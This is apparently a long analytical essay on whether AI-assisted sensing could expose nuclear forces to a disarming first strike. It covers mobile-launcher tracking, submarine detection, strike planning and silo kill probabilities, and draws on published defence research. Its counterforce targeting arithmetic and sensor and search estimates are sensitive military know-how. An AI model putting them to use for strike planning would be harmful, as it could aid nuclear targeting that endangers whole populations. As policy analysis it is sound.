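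Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the attacker more likely to miss launchers. Its chance of confirming each one falls from 99 to 98 percent, so its chance of confirming all 100 falls from 37 to 13 percent. If it instead accepted an alarm from either sensor, it would have a 99 percent chance of flagging all 100, but its list would also contain about 20,000 other vehicles. An attacker that wants to limit damage can use the shorter list of vehicles that both sensors flagged and accept missing a few launchers. For a disarming strike, the attacker needs a list that is both complete and short, which requires more sensors that make unrelated mistakes, or better knowledge of where to look.

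### Is concealment eroding?

Lieber and Press argue that hiding has become much harder because several kinds of progress reinforce one another. Sensors are now more varied, collect more types of signal, observe for longer, record finer detail and send data almost instantly. Early spy satellites ejected their film in canisters, and the first images of a mission could take weeks to reach an analyst.

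Lieber and Press tested the effect on mobile launchers by modelling an American and allied hunt for them in North Korea. They mapped the country's roads and calculated which stretches different sensors could observe through gaps in the mountains. A radar satellite in a suitable orbit could observe 90 percent of the roads on average, and passed within range about two and a half times a day. If the United States and its allies shared data from all 20 of their military and intelligence radar satellites, the time between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

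Lieber and Press then added drones. Four drones that stayed 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory could observe 54 percent of the roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each allowed five minutes to fly towards a suspicious vehicle, could identify targets on 84 percent of the roads. Together, the two groups covered 97 percent.

These percentages measure lines of sight rather than launchers found. A drone with a clear view of a road may still mistake a launcher for a crane, or arrive after the launcher has entered a tunnel. The stealthy drones must also survive air defences and need another sensor to direct their search. North Korea is small and surrounded on three sides by sea or by an American ally. Drones would do much worse in the interior of Russia or China, where an aircraft waiting outside the border would be thousands of kilometres from some launchers.

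The sample proposal published by the Stanton Foundation criticises Lieber and Press for giving too little weight to the gaps between satellite passes. A launcher can travel 16 kilometres unobserved in 24 minutes. Lieber and Press argue in their article that a crew would need to know the satellites' orbits precisely and would have little room for error. That would be difficult for a poorly trained force, but orbits are predictable and a crew can choose a shelter much closer than 16 kilometres away.

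Bracken relies less on satellites and assumes that an attacker will combine many imperfect sources, much as Uber combined existing maps, phones and payment systems into one service. Bracken also expects rapid progress because commercial companies have already developed most of the technology. The argument is plausible, but Bracken supports it mainly by comparison with business. Unlike an Uber passenger, who wants to be found, a launcher crew can leave its phones behind and change its habits once it suspects someone is following it.

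#### The shortage of training data

Loss accepts that AI could help to find launchers but argues that its technical limits keep the improvement marginal. Loss and Joseph Johnson developed this point in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (2019). Kallenborn's *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019) summarises their argument that there are few pictures of nuclear launchers but vast numbers of pictures of commercial trucks. A recognition program learns from examples, so it may never learn to tell the two apart reliably, and better software can't make up for the missing examples.

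Kallenborn replied that an AI system would be only one part of a military search, and that other sensors and human agents could provide more data. Drones could film bases to collect training pictures. Analysts could check the program's suggestions and use what they knew about the enemy's doctrine to narrow the search. The program also wouldn't have to work every day, because the attacker would need to know where everything was only during one brief "window of opportunity". Kallenborn still thought AI unlikely to threaten nuclear forces from day to day, and conceded that outsiders cannot judge whether the secret training data is sufficient.

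Analysts can reject false alarms, such as a tanker that the program has flagged as a launcher, but they won't catch the launchers it misses unless they also examine the unflagged pictures. A window of opportunity for a strike would also be hard to identify, because the attacker would have to know where nearly every launcher was at the same moment, and know that this information was correct.

A shortage of photographs is no longer a good reason to assume that a program can't learn to recognise a known type of launcher. Developers can build a three-dimensional computer model of the launcher from parade photographs and generate thousands of synthetic pictures of it from different angles, in different light and partly hidden by trees. They can also make synthetic radar images by simulating the echoes. A general model first trained on huge collections of unlabelled satellite pictures needs far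 fewer labelled examples to learn a new object.

The scarcity of real launcher pictures is still a good reason to doubt that the attacker can measure how well its program works. To be 95 percent confident that the program misses fewer than one launcher in 100, the attacker would need to test it on about 300 independent, real examples that resemble wartime conditions, without a single miss. Synthetic pictures can't replace these examples because they show only the disguises that the developers thought of. False alarms are easier to measure, since satellites can collect millions of pictures of ordinary trucks. The attacker may therefore know fairly precisely how many ordinary vehicles its program will flag but have only a rough idea of how many launchers it will miss. Loss's underlying objection, that AI cannot make an attacker certain of success, still holds, even though the scarcity of pictures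 for training is now a weaker argument for it.

### The price of following every launcher

Finding one launcher is only a small part of the task, because some others will be hidden when the attacker decides to strike. According to the Stanton Foundation's sample proposal, tracking would have to begin days or even weeks earlier and continue through darkness and bad weather, and only radar can track launchers over large areas in those conditions.

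In a 2021 thesis, MacDonald estimated how often different satellite constellations would detect launchers, using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times under randomly varied conditions. MacDonald then planned attacks on two model forces based on real arsenals, one from a state equal to the attacker and one from a weaker state. These calculations produced the figure of 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald thought such systems were unlikely to undermine deterrence because the defender has cheap countermeasures.

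An older official estimate gives a similar price. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion, including 20 years of operation, according to Fetter and Sankaran. That is $3.1 billion to $4.5 billion per satellite, or about $160 billion to $230 billion for 50. The 21 satellites could have imaged a given area at 1-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising this to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites.

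Since then, small radar satellites have become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE had built and launched 18 by 2024. Each weighed 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million and could produce images with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. But a satellite this small has a weak transmitter and a small antenna, so it would take about 98 of them to search as much area as one of the Congressional Budget Office's large satellites. Those 98 would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion. The office estimated that adding one more large satellite would cost about $1 billion in 2007 prices.

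If MacDonald's 50 satellites had the same power as the large ones in the 2007 study, matching them would take about 4,900 small ones. At ICEYE's prices, these would cost $25 billion to $49 billion to build. If each lasted five years, two decades of coverage would take four generations and cost $98 billion to $196 billion for the satellites alone. Small satellites would therefore reduce the cost, but it would still be high.

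Mass-producing the satellites could cut costs more than cheaper launches would. Putting 4,900 such satellites into orbit would have cost about $27 billion at the Space Shuttle's price of $65,000 per kilogram. At the $1,500 per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, it would cost about $600 million. Launch is already a minor expense, so the total cost now depends mostly on the radars. Starlink communication satellites, which SpaceX makes by the thousand, cost about $250,000 each. If a manufacturer could make small radar satellites for $1 million each, a 20-year supply would cost about $20 billion, which the United States could afford. However, Fetter and Sankaran note that following slow vehicles takes larger antennas or more satellites, so the cheapest design may not be able to track them.

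The planned American constellation of "hundreds" of satellites therefore can't be compared directly with MacDonald's 50. Three hundred satellites as small as ICEYE's could search about as much ground as three of the large ones, while 300 much more powerful satellites might exceed MacDonald's requirement several times over. The Space Force has not published enough about the planned satellites to show which case is closer to the truth.

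Adding satellites would still shorten the gaps between passes. At the rate that Lieber and Press calculated for North Korea, 200 radar satellites would make about 500 passes a day, or one every three minutes on average. A launcher could drive only about 2 kilometres between passes. This would greatly weaken the objection that crews could move in the gaps, and the launchers' survival would depend more on whether the satellites could recognise them and keep working during a war. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, expected that simple changes in how crews operate would keep launchers safe at present, and that technical countermeasures would do so in the near future. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, was more cautious about China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted that an American radar system could track them persistently, but thought that the size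 of the American arsenal meant their survival was not guaranteed.

### In the garrison and in the field

Most of these difficulties disappear while launchers are in their garrisons. The attacker knows where to look, and even small radar satellites can examine a few dozen fixed sites frequently and in detail. Launchers usually sit inside shelters, so the attacker may not know which shelters are occupied, but it can aim at all of them. AI would be most useful here for noticing signs that launchers are about to leave, such as support vehicles gathering outside.

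A launcher is also easiest to identify as it leaves its shelter, because a long vehicle there is far more likely to be a launcher than a similar one on a motorway. False alarms are therefore rare. Lieber and Press calculate that a radar strip 150 kilometres wide, centred on a garrison, would include every road within two hours' drive. An attacker that detects the departure then has to track a vehicle it has already identified, rather than find one among millions.

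Once the launchers are in the field, the attacker will keep losing some and finding others again. If it loses a fraction l of the launchers it is tracking each hour, and finds a fraction r of the missing ones, the share that it is tracking eventually settles at

r / (r + l)

Suppose that each hour an attacker loses track of 5 percent of the launchers it is following and finds 20 percent of the missing ones. On average, it will know the positions of 80 launchers out of 100. Yet any particular missing launcher has a 99.5 percent chance of being found at least once in the next 24 hours. The attacker could therefore find almost every launcher over a day and still be unable to destroy a fifth of them at any given moment.

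If AI cut the hourly losses to 1 percent and raised the share of missing launchers found each hour to 60 percent, the attacker would be tracking about 98 of the 100 at any time. If the chances of tracking each launcher were independent, the attacker would have a 19 percent chance of knowing where all 100 were at a given moment. Against a country with only 10 launchers in the field, the chance would be 85 percent. Better tracking therefore threatens a small force like North Korea's well before it threatens a large one. North Korea is also a small country, which makes its roads easier to watch.

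## Can AI find and follow missile submarines?

The satellites and aircraft that hunt for launchers on land are almost useless against a missile submarine that has dived. Light and radar waves penetrate between a few centimetres and 100 metres of seawater, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of submarine hunting in a warming ocean. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres through water, and sometimes thousands, so navies have hunted submarines mainly by sound since the Second World War.

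### Listening for a submarine

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up a submarine's noise, which comes mostly from its machinery and propeller. The sonar gives off no signal, so the submarine's crew can't tell that anyone is listening. But a single passive sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound. To work out the distance, the hunter has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several positions, or combine its bearings with those of another listener.

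Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It works even against a silent submarine, and the delay before the echo returns gives the distance. But the sound has to travel to the submarine and back for the sonar to detect it, while the submarine's crew can hear the pulse after it has travelled only one way. The crew can therefore usually detect the sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and avoid it.

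Submarines have become so quiet that passive sonar has lost much of its reach, and some have collided as a result. Stefanick notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that two missile submarines, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick, who has researched undersea warfare since 1985, gives the most detailed public account of what a hunt for missile submarines would involve.

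### Detections and false alarms

Waves, animals and merchant ships also make noise in the sea. Sonar software may have to classify thousands or millions of readings an hour as either a possible submarine or just noise.

Suppose a sonar takes a million readings an hour and the noise follows a bell curve. A distant submarine raises a reading by four standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much the noise varies). If operators set the alarm so that noise triggers it once in a million readings, they get one false alarm an hour, and each reading that contains the submarine has a 23 percent chance of triggering it. Raising the alarm's sensitivity can increase that chance to 61 percent, but it also increases the false alarms to 100 an hour.

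Better processing can ease this trade-off. If it made the submarine stand out from the noise by five standard deviations instead of four, the sonar would detect it in 60 percent of readings, still with only one false alarm an hour. Engineers have traditionally achieved this with longer rows of microphones or longer listening times, but both have limits because sound fluctuates as it crosses the ocean and submarines move. AI offers another way to separate the submarine from the noise.

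More computing can't make up for a poor sensor. Tracking software joins separate detections into the path of a moving object, and false alarms can produce paths that look as plausible as real ones. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become too dense, such software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

### How long a search takes

Russia and China each have about 3 million square kilometres of sea near home in which to hide their missile submarines. A sensor that can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away covers 314 square kilometres, or about one ten-thousandth of that area.

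Stefanick calculated how long ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, would take to search an area of this size for five missile submarines. The calculation assumes that each attack submarine detects every missile submarine within 10 kilometres, never has a false alarm, and moves at 10 kilometres an hour to stay quiet. Each would sweep a path 20 kilometres wide and cover 200 square kilometres an hour, so the ten together would need 1,500 hours, or 63 days, to search the whole area.

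That would be enough if the missile submarines stayed still. If they move, some will wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a given submarine in a random search is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where t is the time spent searching, T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, and e is about 2.718. Reaching 95 percent takes about three full sweeps, which Stefanick puts at about 180 days. Even then, the chance of having found all five submarines is only 77 percent. After 60 days it is about 10 percent.

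These figures are optimistic for the hunters. Stefanick assumes that they know which part of the area each submarine patrols and that nobody interferes with them. False contacts would also slow the search. If a hunter met one every ten hours of searching and spent five hours investigating it, the 180 days would become 270.

Doubling the detection range would halve the search time. But to have a 95 percent chance of finding all five submarines within a day, the hunters would have to search almost 300 times as fast. Increasing both the detection range and the number of hunters tenfold would make the search only 100 times as fast.

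American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times larger. Ten hunters as capable as those in Stefanick's example would need about five years to have a 95 percent chance of finding a particular submarine.

### AI and passive sonar

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher who trained in nuclear science and engineering at MIT, assessed the technologies that analysts most often expect to make the oceans transparent. Sanchez found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, would improve the detection of missile submarines, and that the improvement would be gradual. Sanchez based this on order-of-magnitude calculations and the performance of AI programs in unclassified research (seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*). Navies may have better programs that they keep secret.

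Neural networks can learn from recordings to recognise the faint patterns that submarines make. Stefanick reports that they have worked best when engineers combined them with models of how sound travels through the ocean. They still perform worse when the submarine's signal is faint compared with the background, which is when a hunter needs help. No one has published a thorough test of how well they work as noise and water conditions change.

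Navies are already trying these programs at sea. In the summer of 2026, during RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise in the Pacific, Lockheed Martin and the US Navy demonstrated an AI sonar system that operators can retrain quickly, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026). Quick retraining is useful because a submarine can sound different at another speed, in other waters or after a refit. Tom's Hardware reports that Britain plans to build its Atlantic Bastion programme around AI listening systems and widely spread sensors in response to Russian submarine activity.

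Where sound spreads equally in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A program that could recognise a submarine from a quarter as much sound would therefore double the detection range and cut Stefanick's 180-day search to roughly 90 days. Such a gradual improvement would matter a great deal in a long naval war, but a disarming strike requires the positions of all the submarines at once.

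Natural variation can outweigh such a gain. In measurements off Hainan, the island where China bases many of its submarines, a small change in direction could alter the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity.

### Sensors on the seabed

Arrays of microphones fixed to the seabed can be much longer than those on a ship, and they have no engine noise of their own to interfere. The United States began laying such arrays in the 1950s. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study of how far away American systems could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, the main passage from the East China Sea into the Pacific. Broadband listening measures noise across many frequencies, and narrowband listening looks for individual tones.

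| Listening system | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide. Two seabed arrays could just cover it at the longest detection range for a slow submarine, but it would take 25 at the shortest. A missile submarine on patrol has little reason to move fast, so the figures for slow submarines matter more.

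China is developing the most ambitious network, which it calls Transparent Ocean. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes five layers: seabed sensors joined by cables, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software to combine their data. Some of this already exists. In *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (Brookes, 2026), the head of US naval intelligence told the same commission about a Chinese network of fixed and floating platforms, underwater drones and sonar arrays for watching submarines in places such as the South China Sea. Horowitz thinks the complete system is still in development and, because communication under water is so difficult, doubts that AI can make the ocean transparent.

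The limited capacity of underwater links restricts what AI can do with sensor data. Software finds weak signals best when it can compare raw recordings from many sensors before deciding whether a submarine is present. That requires sending far more data than most underwater links can carry. Cables can carry it, but only between fixed places, and an enemy can cut them. Sensors that transmit through the water usually have to process their own recordings and send only short reports, which leave out some of the evidence.

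A Chinese network close to China would mostly threaten American attack submarines that came there to hunt Chinese missile submarines. American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away. The network could therefore do more to protect China's nuclear weapons than to endanger those of the United States.

### Underwater drones

A drone could in principle follow a missile submarine without risking a crew. Its main problem is energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source. Before running out of energy, it could travel for about 29 hours at 19 kilometres an hour, covering 560 kilometres, or for about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering 2,780 kilometres. A missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines give some drones a much longer range, but they are noisy.

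Drones could follow a submarine in relays, but they wouldn't know where the next handover would take place. Stefanick assumes that one drone could call another from 10 kilometres away, which would require a loud signal. Covering 10 million square kilometres would then take one drone in every 10-by-10-kilometre square, or 100,000 in all, plus many more under repair or travelling to and from their stations. Drones that could travel farther wouldn't reduce the number on station, because that number depends on how far they can communicate without giving themselves away. Cheaper drones would reduce the cost, as Pimpale argues about tracking generally, but the submarine could still hear their signals.

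Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, makes a similar point in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), saying that "basic problems of physics" limit communication with underwater drones at a distance. Engineering is slow too. The US Navy's largest underwater drone, the Orca, is about five years late.

Stefanick expected drones to need many years before they could navigate, avoid obstacles and plan a long pursuit by themselves. AI has advanced quickly since then, so this part of the forecast may prove too cautious. Better software would make a drone less dependent on communication, but it wouldn't give the drone more energy or make its motor quieter.

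### Magnetic sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft already carry sensors that can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. It shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker at 6 kilometres and 27,000 times weaker at 30 kilometres.

Quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms, are far more sensitive than older instruments. Some researchers claim that these magnetometers could detect a submarine at 6 kilometres, and an Asia Times article suggests a range of tens of kilometres "in theory". Chinese researchers have tested a quantum sensor on a drone, according to Horowitz, but testing the instrument falls far short of showing that it can find a submarine in an unknown position.

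If a sensor did work reliably at 6 kilometres, a hundred drones carrying such sensors at 400 kilometres an hour could sweep 3 million square kilometres in about six hours. This is far faster than any sonar search, so the claim deserves to be taken seriously.

More sensitive sensors also pick up more background noise. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis, concludes that quantum sensors may improve detection but are unlikely to destabilise deterrence, partly because it is hard to tell a submarine from environmental noise. Sanchez likewise found that quantum sensors don't address what limits detection today. AI may help filter out the noise, and Ocean Science & Technology reports that a company is developing a program for the US Navy that tries to do so. But a defender could deploy magnetic decoys, and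 near Russia or China the drones would also have to survive air defences.

### Radar and lasers from space

Radar can't reach a submerged submarine, but it can sometimes detect its effect on the surface. A moving hull leaves a turbulent wake and underwater waves, which may slightly change the roughness of the sea some distance behind it. American and Soviet scientists studied this for decades, and Chinese researchers are doing so now. The effect is easiest to detect when a submarine moves fast near the surface in calm weather, but a missile submarine on patrol moves slowly at depth. Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar could detect such a submarine reliably without too many false alarms.

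A laser can detect objects below the surface by timing the light that returns. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres per second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide submarine three times as it passed overhead. At one joule per pulse, scanning a single line this way would take about 2 kilowatts of laser power. Scanning a strip 1 kilometre wide, with a line every 10 metres, would take about 200 kilowatts, whereas laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Clouds would also block the beam, and they cover the sky over the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the time.

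Sanchez concluded that detection from space would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Better AI alone could not make it possible, because software can't recover light that never returns to the sensor.

### Out of port and into the open sea

The attacker can avoid most of the search by starting at the submarine's port. Satellites can detect submarines in port and on the surface, and a submarine has to leave through a few known channels. Another submarine waiting outside can try to follow it. Brookes reports that Chinese military academics worry that their submarines face a "high detection risk" from American surveillance as they leave port.

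The US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines in this way during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, later recalled that the Navy could "do a body count" of them, in port and at sea. American submarines were then much quieter and could keep up without being heard. A pursuer that can hear only its target's direction has to move from side to side to work out the distance, so it needs to be faster than the target. Stefanick argues that a pursuer without a clear advantage in both speed and quietness can't trail a submarine reliably for long, and that the United States is very unlikely to regain the lead it once had over Soviet submarines.

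James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not noisy enough for the U.S. Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. The Navy would therefore have to follow each one whenever it went on patrol, even before a crisis. If the Navy were following five submarines, and each pursuer had contact with its target 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of having contact with all five at a given moment would be 59 percent.

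This would occupy scarce attack submarines. The US Navy had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Assigning ten to Russian waters and ten to Chinese waters, as in Stefanick's example, would take 40 percent of the 2022 force. In a war over Taiwan, the Navy would want the same submarines to sink an invasion fleet and protect its aircraft carriers.

The defender can also search for the pursuers. It can lead its missile submarine past hidden sensors that will detect anything following it, a practice known as delousing. It can inspect the hull in port for tracking devices. An attacker might instead mine the exit channels, but the defender can regularly survey the seabed with drones to look for new objects.

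### Why the answer differs by country

The United States has coasts on two oceans and very quiet submarines. Once in deep water, the submarines can go almost anywhere within tens of millions of square kilometres. Their safety depends on this area being too large to search, so the Navy doesn't need to guard them on patrol.

Russian and Chinese submarines have to pass American allies to reach the open ocean. They mostly stay in protected waters near home, called bastions. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is believed to use the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea. Longer-range missiles make it easier to stay in these waters. Brookes says the JL-3 missiles on China's six current missile submarines can reach parts of the United States from China's bastions, and the next generation will reach much more of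 it.

A bastion is easier to search than an ocean but far more dangerous to search. The defender controls the air and the surface, and it can use loud active sonar because its sensors don't have to hide. Stefanick treats the result as two searches running at once. If the hunter needs 60 days on average to find the missile submarine, and the defender's sensors need 20 days on average to find the hunter, then the defender succeeds first with probability

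60 / (60 + 20) = 75 percent

Adding sensors improves the defender's odds further. Each extra month the hunter spends searching is another month in which someone may find it.

The defender can also prolong the search with decoys, mines and jammers. Russia is developing an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. A simpler decoy could play a recording of a real submarine. Decoys work better in shallow water, which filters out the high-pitched sounds that might distinguish them from a real submarine. AI could create more convincing false sounds, though Stefanick expects only a modest gain because recordings already work well. Remote-controlled minefields can make the approaches to a port dangerous for hunters, and jammers can drown out their sonar or block their communications. Drones and sensors are much more useful close to home, where they can recharge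 and send data ashore, than for hunting across an ocean.

For these reasons, Stefanick argues that protection will improve faster than the threat for at least the next 20 years. The argument is strongest for the United States, whose submarines' survival doesn't depend on it. For Russia and China, it assumes they keep control of the air and sea around their bastions, which they might lose in a long war. The attacker can also adopt the defender's methods. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute have urged American submarine crews to use jamming and deception and "learn how to use noise, rather than avoid it".

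Background noise also varies by place and over time. In the deep central South China Sea, it can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, growing traffic has recently raised it by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in intensity. Such noise hides a missile submarine from a hunter's passive sonar, but it can also make the hunter harder for the submarine to hear.

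Climate change will alter these conditions. *Climate Change and Military Power* simulated how sound weakens with distance in six areas, comparing 1970–1999 with 2070–2099. Warmer water and changes in salinity shortened detection ranges significantly in the North Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay, and moderately in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. Ranges changed little near Tenerife or in the South China Sea. British and French submarines in the Atlantic may therefore gain more than Chinese ones near Hainan. The simulations cover only the loss of sound in the water and don't account for improvements in sonar.

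### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

The strongest academic case that the oceans will become transparent is *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues. They assessed whether science would make submarines detectable by the 2050s, using Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to turn uncertain and conflicting evidence into probabilities. They concluded that the oceans were at least "likely", and from some perspectives "very likely", to become transparent, and that better ways of hiding submarines would only reduce the probability from very likely to likely.

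This method suits a 30-year forecast, because the decisive technology may not exist yet. Bradbury and colleagues deliberately considered broad areas of science instead of particular sensors. But their conclusion is hard to check, because a probability based on expert judgement doesn't include a detection range or the number of sensors required. Sanchez and Stefanick start from known physics and find specific obstacles. Their analysis is better evidence about the next two decades, but it can't rule out a discovery that nobody has made yet. That limit matters because navies are now building missile submarines that will still be in service in the 2050s.

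In August 2025 a team of Chinese engineers led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that would direct a submarine hunt in real time. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. According to the German broadcaster DW, it would combine data from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with measurements of the water. DW also suggested that the study might be best seen in the context of psychological warfare.

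Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, gave more specific reasons for doubt, which Asia Times summarised. Achieving that figure would require many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Published reports don't show that China has developed and tested such a network to the necessary standard. Even if the 5 percent figure were correct wherever the sensors were in place, it wouldn't apply to the rest of the ocean. If ten submarines each had an independent 5 percent chance of escape, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one got away.

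The most recent assessment, Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), published in September, supports the sceptics. In it, Jones and David Victor argue that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent for now. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), they think these laws sharply limit the use of AI to link underwater sensors and weapons into a single network, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Their report is not wholly independent of Stefanick's article, since Stefanick is also a fellow at Brookings and thanks Jones for ideas. Sanchez reached a similar view separately.

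Sanchez's reassurance applies only to submarine forces that are "currently survivable". A country with noisy submarines, or with only one at sea at a time, may already be vulnerable to a patient enemy with good conventional sonar. Even a gradual improvement from AI could matter for such a country, because the attacker has to follow only one submarine.

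## What must an attacker still do once a weapon has been found?

After finding a weapon, the attacker still has to choose what to send against it, get permission to strike, hit it and check the result. A silo's survival depends entirely on these later steps, since its position was never secret. Mobile launchers and submarines can still escape during these steps, because they keep moving while the attacker plans the strike and the missiles are in flight.

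### Choosing weapons and getting the order

Suppose an attacker has 300 warheads for 100 silos and 20 launchers in the field. Assigning two warheads to each silo would leave five for each launcher. If the trackers lose sight of one launcher, planners must take warheads from other targets or accept a lower chance of destroying it.

AI could make this replanning much faster. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe software that would re-rank targets as intelligence arrived and prepare new firing plans for officers to check before use.

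An attacker who doesn't know a mobile launcher's current position needs many warheads to destroy it. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen warheads if the launcher must stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or drive off them. At 36 warheads per launcher, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads, more than two thirds of the American total that Li and Wu give.

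AI can prepare options for a leader, who must still decide whether to strike. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) welcomed this agreement but noted that it isn't binding.

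An attacker can choose when to decide on a strike. Its leader could spend weeks considering a strike on silos, which don't move, but a mobile launcher may be gone in minutes. The leader could approve a strike on launchers in advance, to begin as soon as the attacker had located all of them. This would remove the delay, but the leader would have to trust a computer's report with no time to question it. On 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether a president would really accept an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty.

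Flight time is harder still to reduce. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear sites inside Russia or China. Hypersonic gliders, which ride a rocket up and then glide through the atmosphere, arrive only three to six minutes sooner than a ballistic missile on its usual path, and a ballistic missile on a lower path is faster than both.

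The attacker could send the missile new directions in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Today's ballistic missile warheads also can't manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. On a 30-minute flight, a launcher would therefore still have 20 minutes to move after the last possible update. If the launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, the update would cut the area it could be in from about 1,260 square kilometres to 560, which is still far too large for one warhead.

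### Accuracy and the silo

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance of it, called the lethal radius. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the median miss distance. Half of all warheads land closer than this and half land farther away. The standard formula for the chance that one working warhead destroys its target, known as the single-shot kill probability, is

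P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius and the CEP are both 200 metres, the exponent is 1 and the chance of destroying the target is 50 percent. Halving the CEP to 100 metres raises the exponent to 4 and the chance to 94 percent. Getting the same gain from a bigger explosion would take about eight times the yield, because the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield.

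The next table keeps the lethal radius at 200 metres and assumes that one warhead in ten fails to work.

| Median miss distance | One working warhead | One warhead, allowing for failures | Two warheads, allowing for failures | Average survivors among 100 silos, two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% | 14% | 27% | 73 |
| 200 m | 50% | 45% | 70% | 30 |
| 100 m | 94% | 84% | 98% | 2 |
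| 50 m | Over 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 1 |

Reducing the miss distance from 400 to 100 metres lets the attacker destroy 71 more silos. Below 100 metres, almost all the silos that survive do so because the attacker's weapons malfunction, which better accuracy can't prevent.

Lieber and Press made this kind of calculation for real American missiles and a typical hardened silo. Between 1985 and 2017, the chance that one warhead from a land-based missile would destroy the silo rose from 54 to 74 percent. The chance rose much more steeply for submarine missiles, reaching 80 percent for the best warhead on the traditional assumption that a fifth of missiles malfunction. If only a tenth malfunction, which Lieber and Press consider more realistic, the chance would be close to the 90 percent in their Belfer Center article.

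Accuracy also makes it easier to aim several warheads at one silo. Planners used to worry about fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to avoid the blast and radiation. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can destroy later warheads, and it takes about 20 minutes to settle. This limited planners to about two warheads per silo. Misses are the main problem, because they raise dust and leave the silo intact. A missile that malfunctions usually doesn't explode near the target, so the next warhead can still get through. As misses became rare, it became useful to aim a third warhead at the same silo.

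In one model, a 1985 attack that aimed two warheads from land-based missiles at each of 200 silos would have left 42 intact on average. An attack with the best submarine missiles of 2017, assuming 90 percent reliability and three warheads per silo, would leave none, though that figure is a rounded average. If a silo could survive only when all three warheads malfunctioned, and each warhead had an independent 10 percent chance of malfunctioning, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one silo survived.

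AI had little to do with these gains, but it could help an attacker respond when missiles malfunction. American crews have been able to retarget land-based missiles within minutes since the 1990s, and submarine-based missiles since the early 2000s. If a missile fails soon after launch, a reserve missile can take over its targets, and software could choose the best replacement almost instantly. But the replacement would arrive several minutes after the rest of the attack.

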